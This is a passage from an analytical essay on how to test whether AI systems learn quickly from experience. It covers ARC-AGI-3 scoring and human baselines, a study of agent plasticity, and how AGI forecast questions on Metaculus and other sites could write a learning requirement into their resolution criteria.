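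| Mechanism | Plasticity | Sample efficiency | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | Yes, if the model can make use of the text | High, since one instruction may be enough | Until the session ends or the text leaves the window |
| Training on the problem at hand | Yes, for that problem | Can work with a few examples and altered copies of them | None, unless someone saves the new weights |
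| Saved notes and document search | Yes, for what the system can write down | High, since one note may be enough | Indefinite, if the note is right and the system finds it |
| Small added modules such as LoRA | Yes, within the module's capacity | Usually low, though SEAL helps by writing extra material | While the module stays attached, but later updates can damage it |
| Full weight updates | Widest range, but it can decline over many tasks | Usually low | Until later training overwrites it |
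| Sleep framework | Yes, in small models | No direct comparison with people | Almost no loss on earlier languages in Google's own test |
| Self-edited weights | Fixed a tendency not to finish answers, with no new knowledge shown | Needs graded practice answers and repeated test runs | Stays in the weights, but gains have not built up across sessions |

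## How rapid learning is tested, and what current systems score

An examiner can test whether experience improves a system's later behaviour without knowing where the system stores the change, but getting a meaningful result takes some care.

The filing rule the examiner teaches has to be absent from the system's training, because otherwise a good score may only show prior knowledge. The simplest check is to test the system before teaching it. If *a*(0, 0), the share of documents filed correctly before any corrections, is no better than guesswork, the system didn't already know the rule, although it may have practised similar ones. The examiner also has to count the corrections and give people the same task with the same number. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 95% correct after three corrections is impressive. If retention matters, the examiner has to test the system again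 a week later, in a new session, on new documents and some of its old work.

ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, meets the first three conditions fairly well and has no delayed retest.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI tests. The first two versions, from 2019 and 2025, are coloured grid puzzles. The test-taker works out a rule from a few solved examples and applies it to a new grid. AI models now do very well on both versions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second.

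ARC Prize suspects that some of this success came from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test's third version, describes a trial of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention colours or the test's name, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the test's colour code. Because a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the reasoning that worked, after which it hardly needs to adapt to a new puzzle.

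The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do, which object they control and how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each has at least six levels, and the later ones combine things the player had to work out earlier.

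Like Chollet's original puzzles, the games assume only what people seem to know from very early in life, including that things fall and bounce, that shapes have insides and outsides, and that some objects pursue goals. They use no letters, numbers, real-world pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Under the designers' test for novelty, two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random button-pressing must not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries, although the designers make some exceptions for the easy first level. Only 25 of the games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and deliberately different.

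### How the score counts experience

For each level a system completes, the basic score is:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline. If people need 20 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the human median number of actions, since finishing after that would score almost nothing.

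These actions include the ones used to find out how the game works. Suppose a level takes 12 moves for someone who already knows the rules, and the human baseline is 20, so people use about 8 moves to explore. A system that explores for 28 moves and then plays perfectly uses 40 in total and loses three quarters of the credit. The score therefore measures sample efficiency, but it also penalizes wasted moves after the rules are clear.

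A system can earn up to 115% on a level by beating the baseline, which lets it make up for one bad level. (The formula in the launch paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the limit as 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6, so the last level is worth 6/21 of the score and the first 1/21. A system that fails the last level can't score more than 15/21, or 71%.

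*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points.

### Which humans set the baseline

ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants got the same information as the AI models, had a single attempt at each game, and were paid $5 for every game they finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median after finding that one lucky early choice could set the baseline.

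When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten. All ten players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all the public games, ARC Prize's figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games are harder. An average person would therefore score well below 100%, and the baseline for the last levels comes from the minority who reached them.

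*momom2's Shortform*, a forum user's post, describes the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI as "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. This seems too harsh, because a test of whether machines can learn what people can learn has to use things that people can learn. But ARC Prize excluded games that too few people solved and had no corresponding rule for games that AI models found easy, so the test can't show whether there are games that machines learn and people don't. The complaint about the baseline is also fair. A definition that requires a system to learn as fast as the *average* person would need a pass mark below 100%, and ARC Prize hasn't said what that would be.

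### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The best model scored 0.50% at the launch in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models did no better. Scores then rose quickly. All the scores below are for private games with ARC Prize's standard setup, and the GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

| Model | Developer | Score |
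| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 62.7% |

It isn't clear how much of the rise reflects a better general ability to learn. Anthropic didn't explain the jump to 30.2%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes specially labelled data and targeted training as plausible causes. Developers can't easily train on the private games, but they can train on thousands of similar ones. A model trained that way would still have to learn each new game's rules, but it would have had a lot of practice at learning games, so its score would be weaker evidence of how it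 would cope with a filing room.

Anthropic and Google have both released stronger models since Astra. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results for Claude Fable 5.2 in programming and office work, but none for ARC-AGI-3. It also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with Astra's 29.8%, and that its skill extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. These results are good evidence of breadth, but they don't show whether the model would do better on its hundredth attempt at a task than on its first.

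### What the harness lets a model keep

In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model's written reply carries over to its next turn but its hidden reasoning doesn't, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. Astra wrote very compact notes. In one game, it recorded a plan to make three changes to coloured mechanisms, in order, as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

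| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping earlier reasoning mattered far more than increasing reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games that both setups solved, the adapter used about half as many tokens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar earlier result. The same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July.

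Astra's lower score is probably due in large part to forgetting between turns. The standard harness is like wiping the filing-room employee's memory after every document and leaving only a card of notes. A very good note-taker could still manage, but this would be a poor way to measure how fast someone learns.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing developers because it treats every model the same, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Someone asking what a customer's system can learn has more reason to use the adapter figure, provided the customer gets those features. Any comparison between models should use the same setup for both. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

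A harness that would help with any long task also differs from one that contains somebody's strategy for these games. A team at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another public game, but in yet another the score stayed at 0%. ARC Prize concludes that scores achieved with such specially built harnesses are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI, because much of the intelligence comes from the people who built them.

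In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, a model that understands the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In a comment on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. On this evidence, language models can now learn at least some new tasks without vastly more experience than people need.

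They still cost more than human players. The standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus if they finished.

### What ARC-AGI-3 leaves out

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Both at the launch and after Astra's results, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games have a small fixed format, the same action always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. In a filing room, by contrast, two colleagues may correct the same lease in different ways, and nobody says when the work is complete.

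For a definition, the test's most important omission is retention across days. Each player sees a game only once. Players must remember the early levels during the later ones, but a person's successful attempt typically lasts about eight minutes. A model that forgot everything it had learned as soon as it finished a game could still score 100%, so Astra's score is no evidence that it retains what it learns beyond a single session.

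ARC Prize could fill this gap by inviting people and models back a week later to play new levels of the same games. The levels would have to be new for the same reason that the documents do. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, an experiment by the software company Agno that reused levels, models played the 25 public games with manuals saved from earlier play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% in 9,422 actions without manuals. With them, it scored 100% in two runs, using 7,891 and 7,189 actions, and 94.8% in a third. Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.8% and 96.4% using manuals that GPT-5.6 Sol had written.

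Saved manuals can be useful, even to a different model. But they presumably described the same games, so the improvement may come mostly from remembering answers. Agno, which sells software for building AI agents, ran the experiment itself, on games that anyone can study.

### Learning from one game to the next

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing whether a system improves with experience and stays improved. The researchers froze the models' weights but let the models save notes, strategies and small programs. In chess, a model played 16 games, studied what had gone wrong and revised its saved material, then repeated this cycle until it had done it 20 times. After each revision, it also played 12 test games against similar opponents and 12 against stronger ones, without ever seeing the results. Every game began in a fresh session, so the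 model could carry over only what it had saved. The researchers did much the same with small versions of the board games Go and Hex, and with NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game.

They define agent plasticity as the improvement on test games divided by the cost of learning:

plasticity = (*S*ₜ − *S*₀) / *C*ₜ

*S*₀ is the score before any learning, *S*ₜ is the score after *t* revisions, and *C*ₜ is the total cost of practice and revision up to that point, in thousands of dollars. If a model goes from 20 to 60 points for $200, its plasticity is 200 points per $1,000. If another $200 brings no improvement, its plasticity falls to 100. The main version of the measure ends when a fitted curve has completed 90% of its rise, so that spending after a model has stopped improving doesn't lower its plasticity.

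This combines the size of a change with the resources needed to produce it, and counts only changes that last into a new session. It is broader than plasticity, which here means only the ability to change.

| Model | Test score in the harder chess condition, before and after | Plasticity over chess, Go and Hex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% to 73.3% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% to 66.4% | 233 |
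| GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0% to 36.9% | 298 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Small gain (0% to 19.0% in the easier condition) | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Little change | 0 |

Claude Fable 5 finished far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at chess, but over the three board games, each point of improvement cost about five times as much with Fable 5 as with Sol. A definition based on broad skill would therefore favour Fable 5, while one based on learning might favour Sol.

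The ranking didn't carry over to NetHack, where Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tripled its average score, from about 2,000 to 6,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved at Hex but declined at Go. Gains were usually smaller against stronger opponents. If a learning requirement relied on a single number, whether a system met it would probably depend heavily on the task.

Several models saved useful material but then did not use it. GPT-5.6 Luna made no use of its saved tools or notes on about 98% of the chess moves where they were relevant, compared with 2% to 6% for the four top-ranked models. GPT-5.5 repeatedly wrote itself an instruction to load its chess program immediately, but still spent its first few steps listing and reading files. Checking only whether a system had saved the right notes would not reveal this failure.

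The study is weaker on the other conditions of a fair test. Language models already encounter chess in training. Much of Fable 5's work was writing a chess engine and fixing its faults, such as by giving it more time to think in endgames, so it was partly using knowledge it already had. Singh and colleagues report no human baseline, although a person who had played 320 practice games would surely have improved too. They also say they can't separate the benefit of the games from that of the extra computation. A model that spent the same money thinking about chess, without playing, might have gained nearly as much. And because they measure cost in dollars, a supplier could raise its model's measured plasticity by cutting prices. They did not test Astra.

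### AlphaStar and the speed of human learning

The usual evidence that machines learn slowly comes from training. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that played StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. By one account, this self-play amounted to 60,000 years of game time. Even a professional who reached the top at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth would have practiced for only 23.3 years, so AlphaStar's self-play lasted about 2,570 times as long.

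The 60,000 years may be the total for all the agents in AlphaStar's league, a population that DeepMind trained by having them play against one another. When DeepMind announced the version that beat two professionals, in January 2019, it said each agent had up to 200 years of experience. For the later version, which reached the game's top rank, DeepMind trained 12 agents at a time. If they shared the 60,000 years equally, each had 5,000. The last column replaces the lifelong player with someone who practised 8 hours a day for ten years, or 3.3 years of practice in all.

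| AlphaStar's experience | Years | Compared with 23.3 years | Compared with 3.3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full figure, as one agent's | 60,000 | 2,570 times | 18,000 times |
| One of 12 equal shares | 5,000 | 214 times | 1,500 times |
| One agent of the earlier version | 200 | 9 times | 60 times |

AlphaStar needed far more practice than a person on any of these counts, but the ratio of 2,500 is unreliable. Each agent improved by playing rivals that exposed its weaknesses, which is a reason to count the whole league's practice. But human professionals also learn from rivals, so the same reasoning would require counting the practice of everyone they learned from.

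The comparison also has little to do with learning after deployment, because a system that learns very slowly in training can still learn quickly in use. AlphaStar did all its practice before it played the public, and learned nothing after that. Astra's training was also enormous, but it then picked up unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful player.

### Evolution and schooling as training

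One objection to all such ratios is that people don't start from nothing either. Animals that see, move and pursue goals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the knowledge that ARC-AGI-3 relies on, such as that objects persist, may well come partly from that evolution. An adult player also has decades of experience. If a model's training counts as practice, it seems unfair not to count people's evolution and experience too.

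The common reply is that people also learn quickly in fields too recent for evolution to have prepared them. For example, a student can write simple programs after a few weeks. Ilya Sutskever made this point in his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks evolution may explain much of our skill at seeing and moving, but that our ability to learn mathematics and programming suggests we have a better general way of learning.

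Programming draws on older abilities, such as language and planning, so it isn't a perfect example. Evolution could also have produced the general way of learning, but then its role would be more like that of the engineers who designed a learner than that of the practice the learner had. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge of anything.

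Schooling doesn't close the gap either, at least for text. Someone who takes in 40,000 tokens a day, the figure used earlier for an office worker, will have met about 290 million by the age of 20. A single trillion tokens is more than 3,000 times as many, and developers train large models on several trillion. (This leaves out everything the person has seen, heard and touched, which may be worth a great deal.)

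The dispute matters less than it seems to for a definition that concerns learning after deployment. Evolution, school and training all happened before the test, and an examiner can treat them as prior knowledge on both sides, as Chollet's definition does. The new employee and the filing assistant each get three corrections to a rule that neither has seen before. Their results then show how quickly the assistant learns compared with the employee, regardless of the employee's 20 years of school or the trillions of words the assistant read in training.

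## Writing the requirement into an AGI forecast question

People already bet on AGI questions that mention learning. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, a play-money market, describes AGI as able to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", along with reasoning, planning and much else. Suppose a filing assistant needs eight corrections where a new employee needs three. A judge couldn't tell from the wording whether eight counts as quick, so two people could agree about what the assistant can do and still bet against each other. The market stood at 15% in May 2026, and nobody can tell how much of the doubt was about the meaning of "quickly" rather than about AI.

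Other forecasts don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article in Korean, asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich's report grades its old predictions (of last year's ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed) and requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" states no conditions to check.

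### The tasks and the people

A learning condition first has to define which tasks count as new. In April 2026 the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. In September GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, the dungeon game, on its third attempt. But Kenny (2026) explains in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that Astra played "open book" and could even read the game's source code. Astra's win might count under a question that said only "learns a difficult game", but it clearly wouldn't if the question required an unfamiliar game. Astra's results on ARC Prize's private games are much better evidence against Togelius's claim.

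The judge needs to test the system before any teaching, and needs a rule for discarding tasks that the system can already do well. The question should also specify the kind of work to be learned, since a system may learn board games quickly but not bookkeeping.

Which people the question counts matters just as much. Suppose ten office workers learn a filing rule. Six of them need 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 corrections, and the other four never master it. The median for the six who succeed is 3.5, but counting the four who fail as the slowest raises the median to 5.5. If the question allows a system twice the human median, the limit is 7 corrections in the first case and 11 in the second. The assistant that needs eight would fail or pass depending on whether the question counts people who never learn the rule, which most question writers wouldn't think to mention.

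### How to count experience

Two questions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, set very different limits on how much experience a system can have while learning a game. Both use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. One question, discussed below, allows up to 100 hours of play. The other, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows 30 minutes, which is 200 times stricter. A system that needed ten hours would count as a quick learner under the first question but not the second.

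The question also has to define how hours are counted. An enthusiast had Astra play through the puzzle game *Portal* with software that paused the game while the model was thinking. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the edited video lasts about 2 hours and the full recording about 24. Astra would therefore meet a five-hour limit only if the time spent paused didn't count.

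If a definition is about sample efficiency, the game's clock is the better choice. ARC Prize draws the same distinction between action efficiency (how much experience of an environment a system needs) and cost efficiency (how much computing it uses). Counting actions or corrections avoids clocks, but the count must also cover anything the system reads. If it can study a manual or somebody else's notes first, a count of three corrections leaves out most of the teaching. The writer of a question about NetHack would have to specify whether Astra's two lost games count too.

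### Passing, remembering and forgetting

A pass mark is reliable only if the test has enough items. If a system files 90% of documents correctly in the long run, and the judge requires at least 18 out of 20, it will fail about a third of the time by bad luck. If the judge requires at least 85 out of 100, it will pass about 96% of the time. If the question doesn't state the number of items, a supporter can repeat a short test until the system passes by luck.

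If the question doesn't require a later retest, a system that retains what it learns only until the session ends could qualify. But a week's delay is a weak test by itself, because a program that sits idle doesn't forget anything. People forget partly because they do other things in the meantime. The question should therefore require the system to do other work during the delay and then take the retest in a new session.

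The question also has to limit the loss of old skills, both on average and for each skill. Suppose a judge checks 50 old skills and requires only that the average score fall by no more than two percentage points. A system with perfect scores could lose one skill completely, such as arithmetic, and still pass, because its average would fall by exactly two points.

### Computing cost and outside help

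If the question sets no limit on cost, a developer could run thousands of copies of a system on the same three corrections and keep whichever copy worked. Someone interested only in sample efficiency might accept that, since the system would still have learned from three corrections. A forecaster interested in jobs would not accept it if teaching the system one filing rule cost more than an employee's salary.

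A cost limit must also specify whose price counts. The *Portal* run would have cost $571 at OpenAI's rates for developers, but the enthusiast paid through a $200 subscription. A person paid $30 an hour for the same two hours would cost $60. If the limit were five times that, or $300, the run would fail at the developers' price and pass at the subscription price. Another drawback of any limit in money is that a system can start to meet it because prices fell.

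Outside help is the easiest thing to overlook. In September 2026 a decision-making model called Jev finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week, while Claude Opus 5 watched the log and rewrote the options Jev could choose from, and viewers sent in tips. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) counts 474 entries in the list of changes. Most paired a failure with a correction, such as one made after Jev had walked into the same closed entrance 53 times. Much of the learning therefore took place outside Jev. In the NetHack run, by contrast, Astra had written its own harness, so the improvements were its own work.

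A finished product doesn't show how much human help the AI had, so a judge has to watch the process or have a complete log. For example, *Hurtling through 2026*, which grades a set of forecasts, considers whether an AI can make a decent story game from a one-paragraph prompt. Shops already sell games described as almost entirely AI-made, but the author suspects that most involved human revision beyond a one-paragraph prompt.

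### An illustrative clause

The following wording settles all these choices. It is only an illustration, and most of the numbers could reasonably be higher or lower.

A system meets the learning condition if a single version of it, on sale to the public, passes this test by the closing date:

1. Three examiners with no ties to an AI developer invent 20 office tasks and keep them private. They discard any task on which the system gets 30% or more of the items right before teaching.
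2. Thirty office workers who are new to the task learn each one from a written introduction and up to 40 corrections. The examiners record how many corrections each worker needs to get nine out of ten new items right. Workers who never manage it stay in the count as the slowest, and the examiners discard any task that half or more of them fail.
3. The system gets the same introduction and twice the median worker's number of corrections. It must then get at least 85 of 100 new items right on at least 16 of the 20 tasks.
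4. Seven days later, after at least 30 hours of other work, the system starts a new session. On at least 16 of the tasks it passed, it must get 80 of another 100 new items right or match the median worker's retest, whichever is lower.
5. The examiners test 50 of the system's older skills before the teaching and after the retest, with 400 questions on each. The average may fall by at most 2 percentage points and no single skill by more than 10.
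6. At the developer's public price per token, teaching and testing the system costs no more than five times a worker's wages for the same tasks.
7. From the first lesson to the end of the retest, only the system itself may change its weights, its harness or its notes.
8. The examiners publish the results and decide disputes by majority. If nobody has run the test by the closing date, the condition counts as unmet.

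The human part of the test is affordable. Teaching each of 20 tasks to 30 workers takes 600 lessons. If each lesson takes an hour and each retest half an hour, wages at $30 an hour come to $27,000. Writing 20 unfamiliar tasks with hundreds of items each would probably cost more.

The last rule exists because forecasts often fail when nobody runs the test. A system might be able to pass in 2028 but not be tested until 2031. A question writer could instead cancel the question if nobody runs the test, but forecasters would then have less reason to think carefully about it.

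### The three systems under the clause

In the filing room the median worker needs three corrections, so each system gets six. The fixed-skill system is no better after six than before. The session-only learner passes on the first day and fails a week later. The slow learner, which needs three hundred, has barely begun. Removing one rule at a time shows which rule excludes which system:

| System | Whole clause | Without the retest | Without the limit on corrections |
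| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-skill system | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Session-only learner | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Slow learner | Fails | Fails | Passes if it stays within the cost limit |

The session-only learner could pass if combined with a harness that let it save its own notes, and this is deliberate. If an employee wrote the notes, the seventh rule would exclude the combination.

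The assistant that needs eight corrections fails because the clause allows only six, twice the human number. It would pass if the clause allowed three times the human number. Nothing about intelligence favours two over three, but writing the multiple into the question at least lets people see when they disagree about the threshold.

### The first Metaculus question

The best-known forecast question with a learning condition is Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI". The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can:

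- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that judges mistake for people
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd problems, which turn on what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
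- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The last condition does test sample efficiency, but it doesn't require the learning to happen after deployment. A developer could train a new network on 99 hours of play, include it in the system and release the result with frozen weights. The game is also famous enough for walkthroughs to be in any large model's training data. The condition doesn't require a delayed retest or a check on old skills. If a person needed an hour to explore the temple, a system could take almost a hundred times as long and still pass.

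The condition on SAT exams is a second, less noticed limit on experience, and it applies to training. Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes far more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders usually can't check. On a strict reading, a system could therefore fail to qualify even if it solves open problems in mathematics. A judge might well waive the condition, but forecasters would then have to predict whether the judge will do so.

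Metaculus accepts either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. *Long list of AI questions* recommends a similar "resolution council" for questions that unavoidably require judgement. Such a panel is useful for borderline cases, but it is a poor substitute for numbers, because nobody can know years in advance what its members will consider quick.

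### The second Metaculus question and the expert panel

Metaculus has a more demanding question about the "first general AI system". A Manifold market that copies its criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists four conditions, none of which mentions learning. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with difficult questions, assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, score highly on a broad set of exam questions, and score 90% on a set of programming problems.

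The Turing test could still test for learning. The judges are supposed to ask questions that favour people, so one of them could invent a card game and see whether the candidate improves over ten rounds. This would expose the fixed-skill system but not the session-only learner, because the two-hour test is a single session. Whether the slow learner passed would depend on whether any judge tried this.

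Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry, that "a rigid model" unable to create new capabilities for itself might still count. The market gave a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak, but it had very few bets, and its outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the Metaculus criteria AGI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), gives a third definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

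This definition doesn't mention learning either, but the words "every occupation" make it much stricter than a 90% average would be. Suppose 5% of all office tasks require rapid learning after deployment. A system that can't learn that way could still do the other 95%. But if the figure for psychotherapists is 15%, the system can do at most 85% of their tasks and fails the definition. Whether the definition requires rapid learning therefore depends on the occupation with the largest share of tasks that need it.

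Another phrase, which sets the standard at professionals' performance in 2025, has the opposite effect. The published definition doesn't say whether the tasks are those of 2025 or those of the year the system is released. If they are those of 2025, a developer in 2035 could prepare a system for every one of them, and the system would never have to cope with a change in the work.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Forecasting Research Institute |
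| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning condition | One video game | None stated | None stated |
| Limit on experience | Under 100 hours of play, fewer than ten SAT exams | None | None |
| Human standard | Tasks easy for a typical college-educated person | Tasks that at least some people can do | 90th-percentile professional |
| Delayed retest | No | No | Only if the job involves one |
| Cost limit | None | None | Five times human labour |
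| Who decides a dispute | Question author and two experts | Question author and two experts | Majority of the panel |

### What the forecasts say

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the first Metaculus question in January 2020. Copies of the site from three dates show how the medians have moved:

| Question | 30 October 2025 | 20 June 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
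| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 23 June 2028 | 3 September 2027 |
| First general AI system | June 2033 | February 2033 | 8 November 2030 |

Between June and October, the first median moved about nine months earlier and the second more than two years earlier. By October, Metaculus users put a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. The question resolves to the date when a system's abilities became public, even if a judge recognizes them later, so some forecasters evidently thought that a qualifying system might already exist.

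The question with a learning condition has the earlier median, but the two questions also differ in their other conditions, and building a model car is much harder for a language model than resolving pronouns. The gap between the medians therefore doesn't show how the learning condition affects the forecast date. To measure that effect, a site would have to ask the same question with and without the condition. It is also unclear how many users predict when the listed criteria will be met rather than when "AGI" in their own sense will arrive.

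The Forecasting Research Institute's numbers come from a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Since the year depends on AGI arriving at all, the chance by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts put three quarters of the conditional probability before 2065. By simple interpolation, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. (Combining medians from separate questions like this gives only a rough figure.)

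Those dates come from before Astra and may already be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In the survey itself, for example, participants forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The medians were between 3 and 4 hours, and a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

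### How an extra condition changes the probability

Adding a condition can never bring a forecast date forward. Every system that meets the longer definition also meets the shorter one, so the longer definition can't come true first. The probability is:

P(broad skill and rapid learning) = P(broad skill) × P(rapid learning, given broad skill)

If a broad definition has a 60% chance of being met by some year, and a system that meets it has a 50% chance of also learning rapidly, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The next table extends this invented example to other years, assuming developers get better at meeting the broad definition and at building systems that learn rapidly.

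| By the end of | Broad skill | Rapid learning, given broad skill | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| 2030 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 2032 | 70% | 65% | 46% |
| 2035 | 80% | 75% | 60% |

The median for broad skill alone is around 2029, and the median for both is around 2033. Two people with identical views about AI could publish dates four years apart because only one of them requires learning. The question must also say that the *same* system has to do both, or one company's broad system and another's fast learner might together satisfy it.

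The chance of having both broad skill and rapid learning by 2030 is the 60% chance of a broadly skilled system times the 50% chance of rapid learning if such a system exists, or 30%. Multiplying the 60% by the overall chance of rapid learning would wrongly treat the two as independent. For example, if the chance of a fast learner is only 12.5% without a broadly skilled system, the overall chance of rapid learning is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 35%. The product is then 0.6 × 0.35 = 21%, which is nearly a third too low.

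There is good reason to expect broad skill and rapid learning to go together, since more money, more computing power and better research methods would help with both. Broad skill also includes some learning. Under a strict enough definition of broad skill, the probability of rapid learning given broad skill would be close to 100%, and adding the requirement would hardly change the forecast. But if companies can sell frozen models and replace them every few months, broad skill might instead arrive early and reduce the incentive to work on learning.

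The same problem affects the proposal in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* to split AGI into five abilities and forecast each one: continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and the generation of creative ideas. This would show which ability a forecaster thinks will come last. But if each has a 50% chance of arriving by some year, the chance of having all five by then is 50% if they always arrive together and about 3% if they are independent, and it could be lower still. Forecasters would still have to estimate the chance of all five directly.

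### Forecasts that depend on learning

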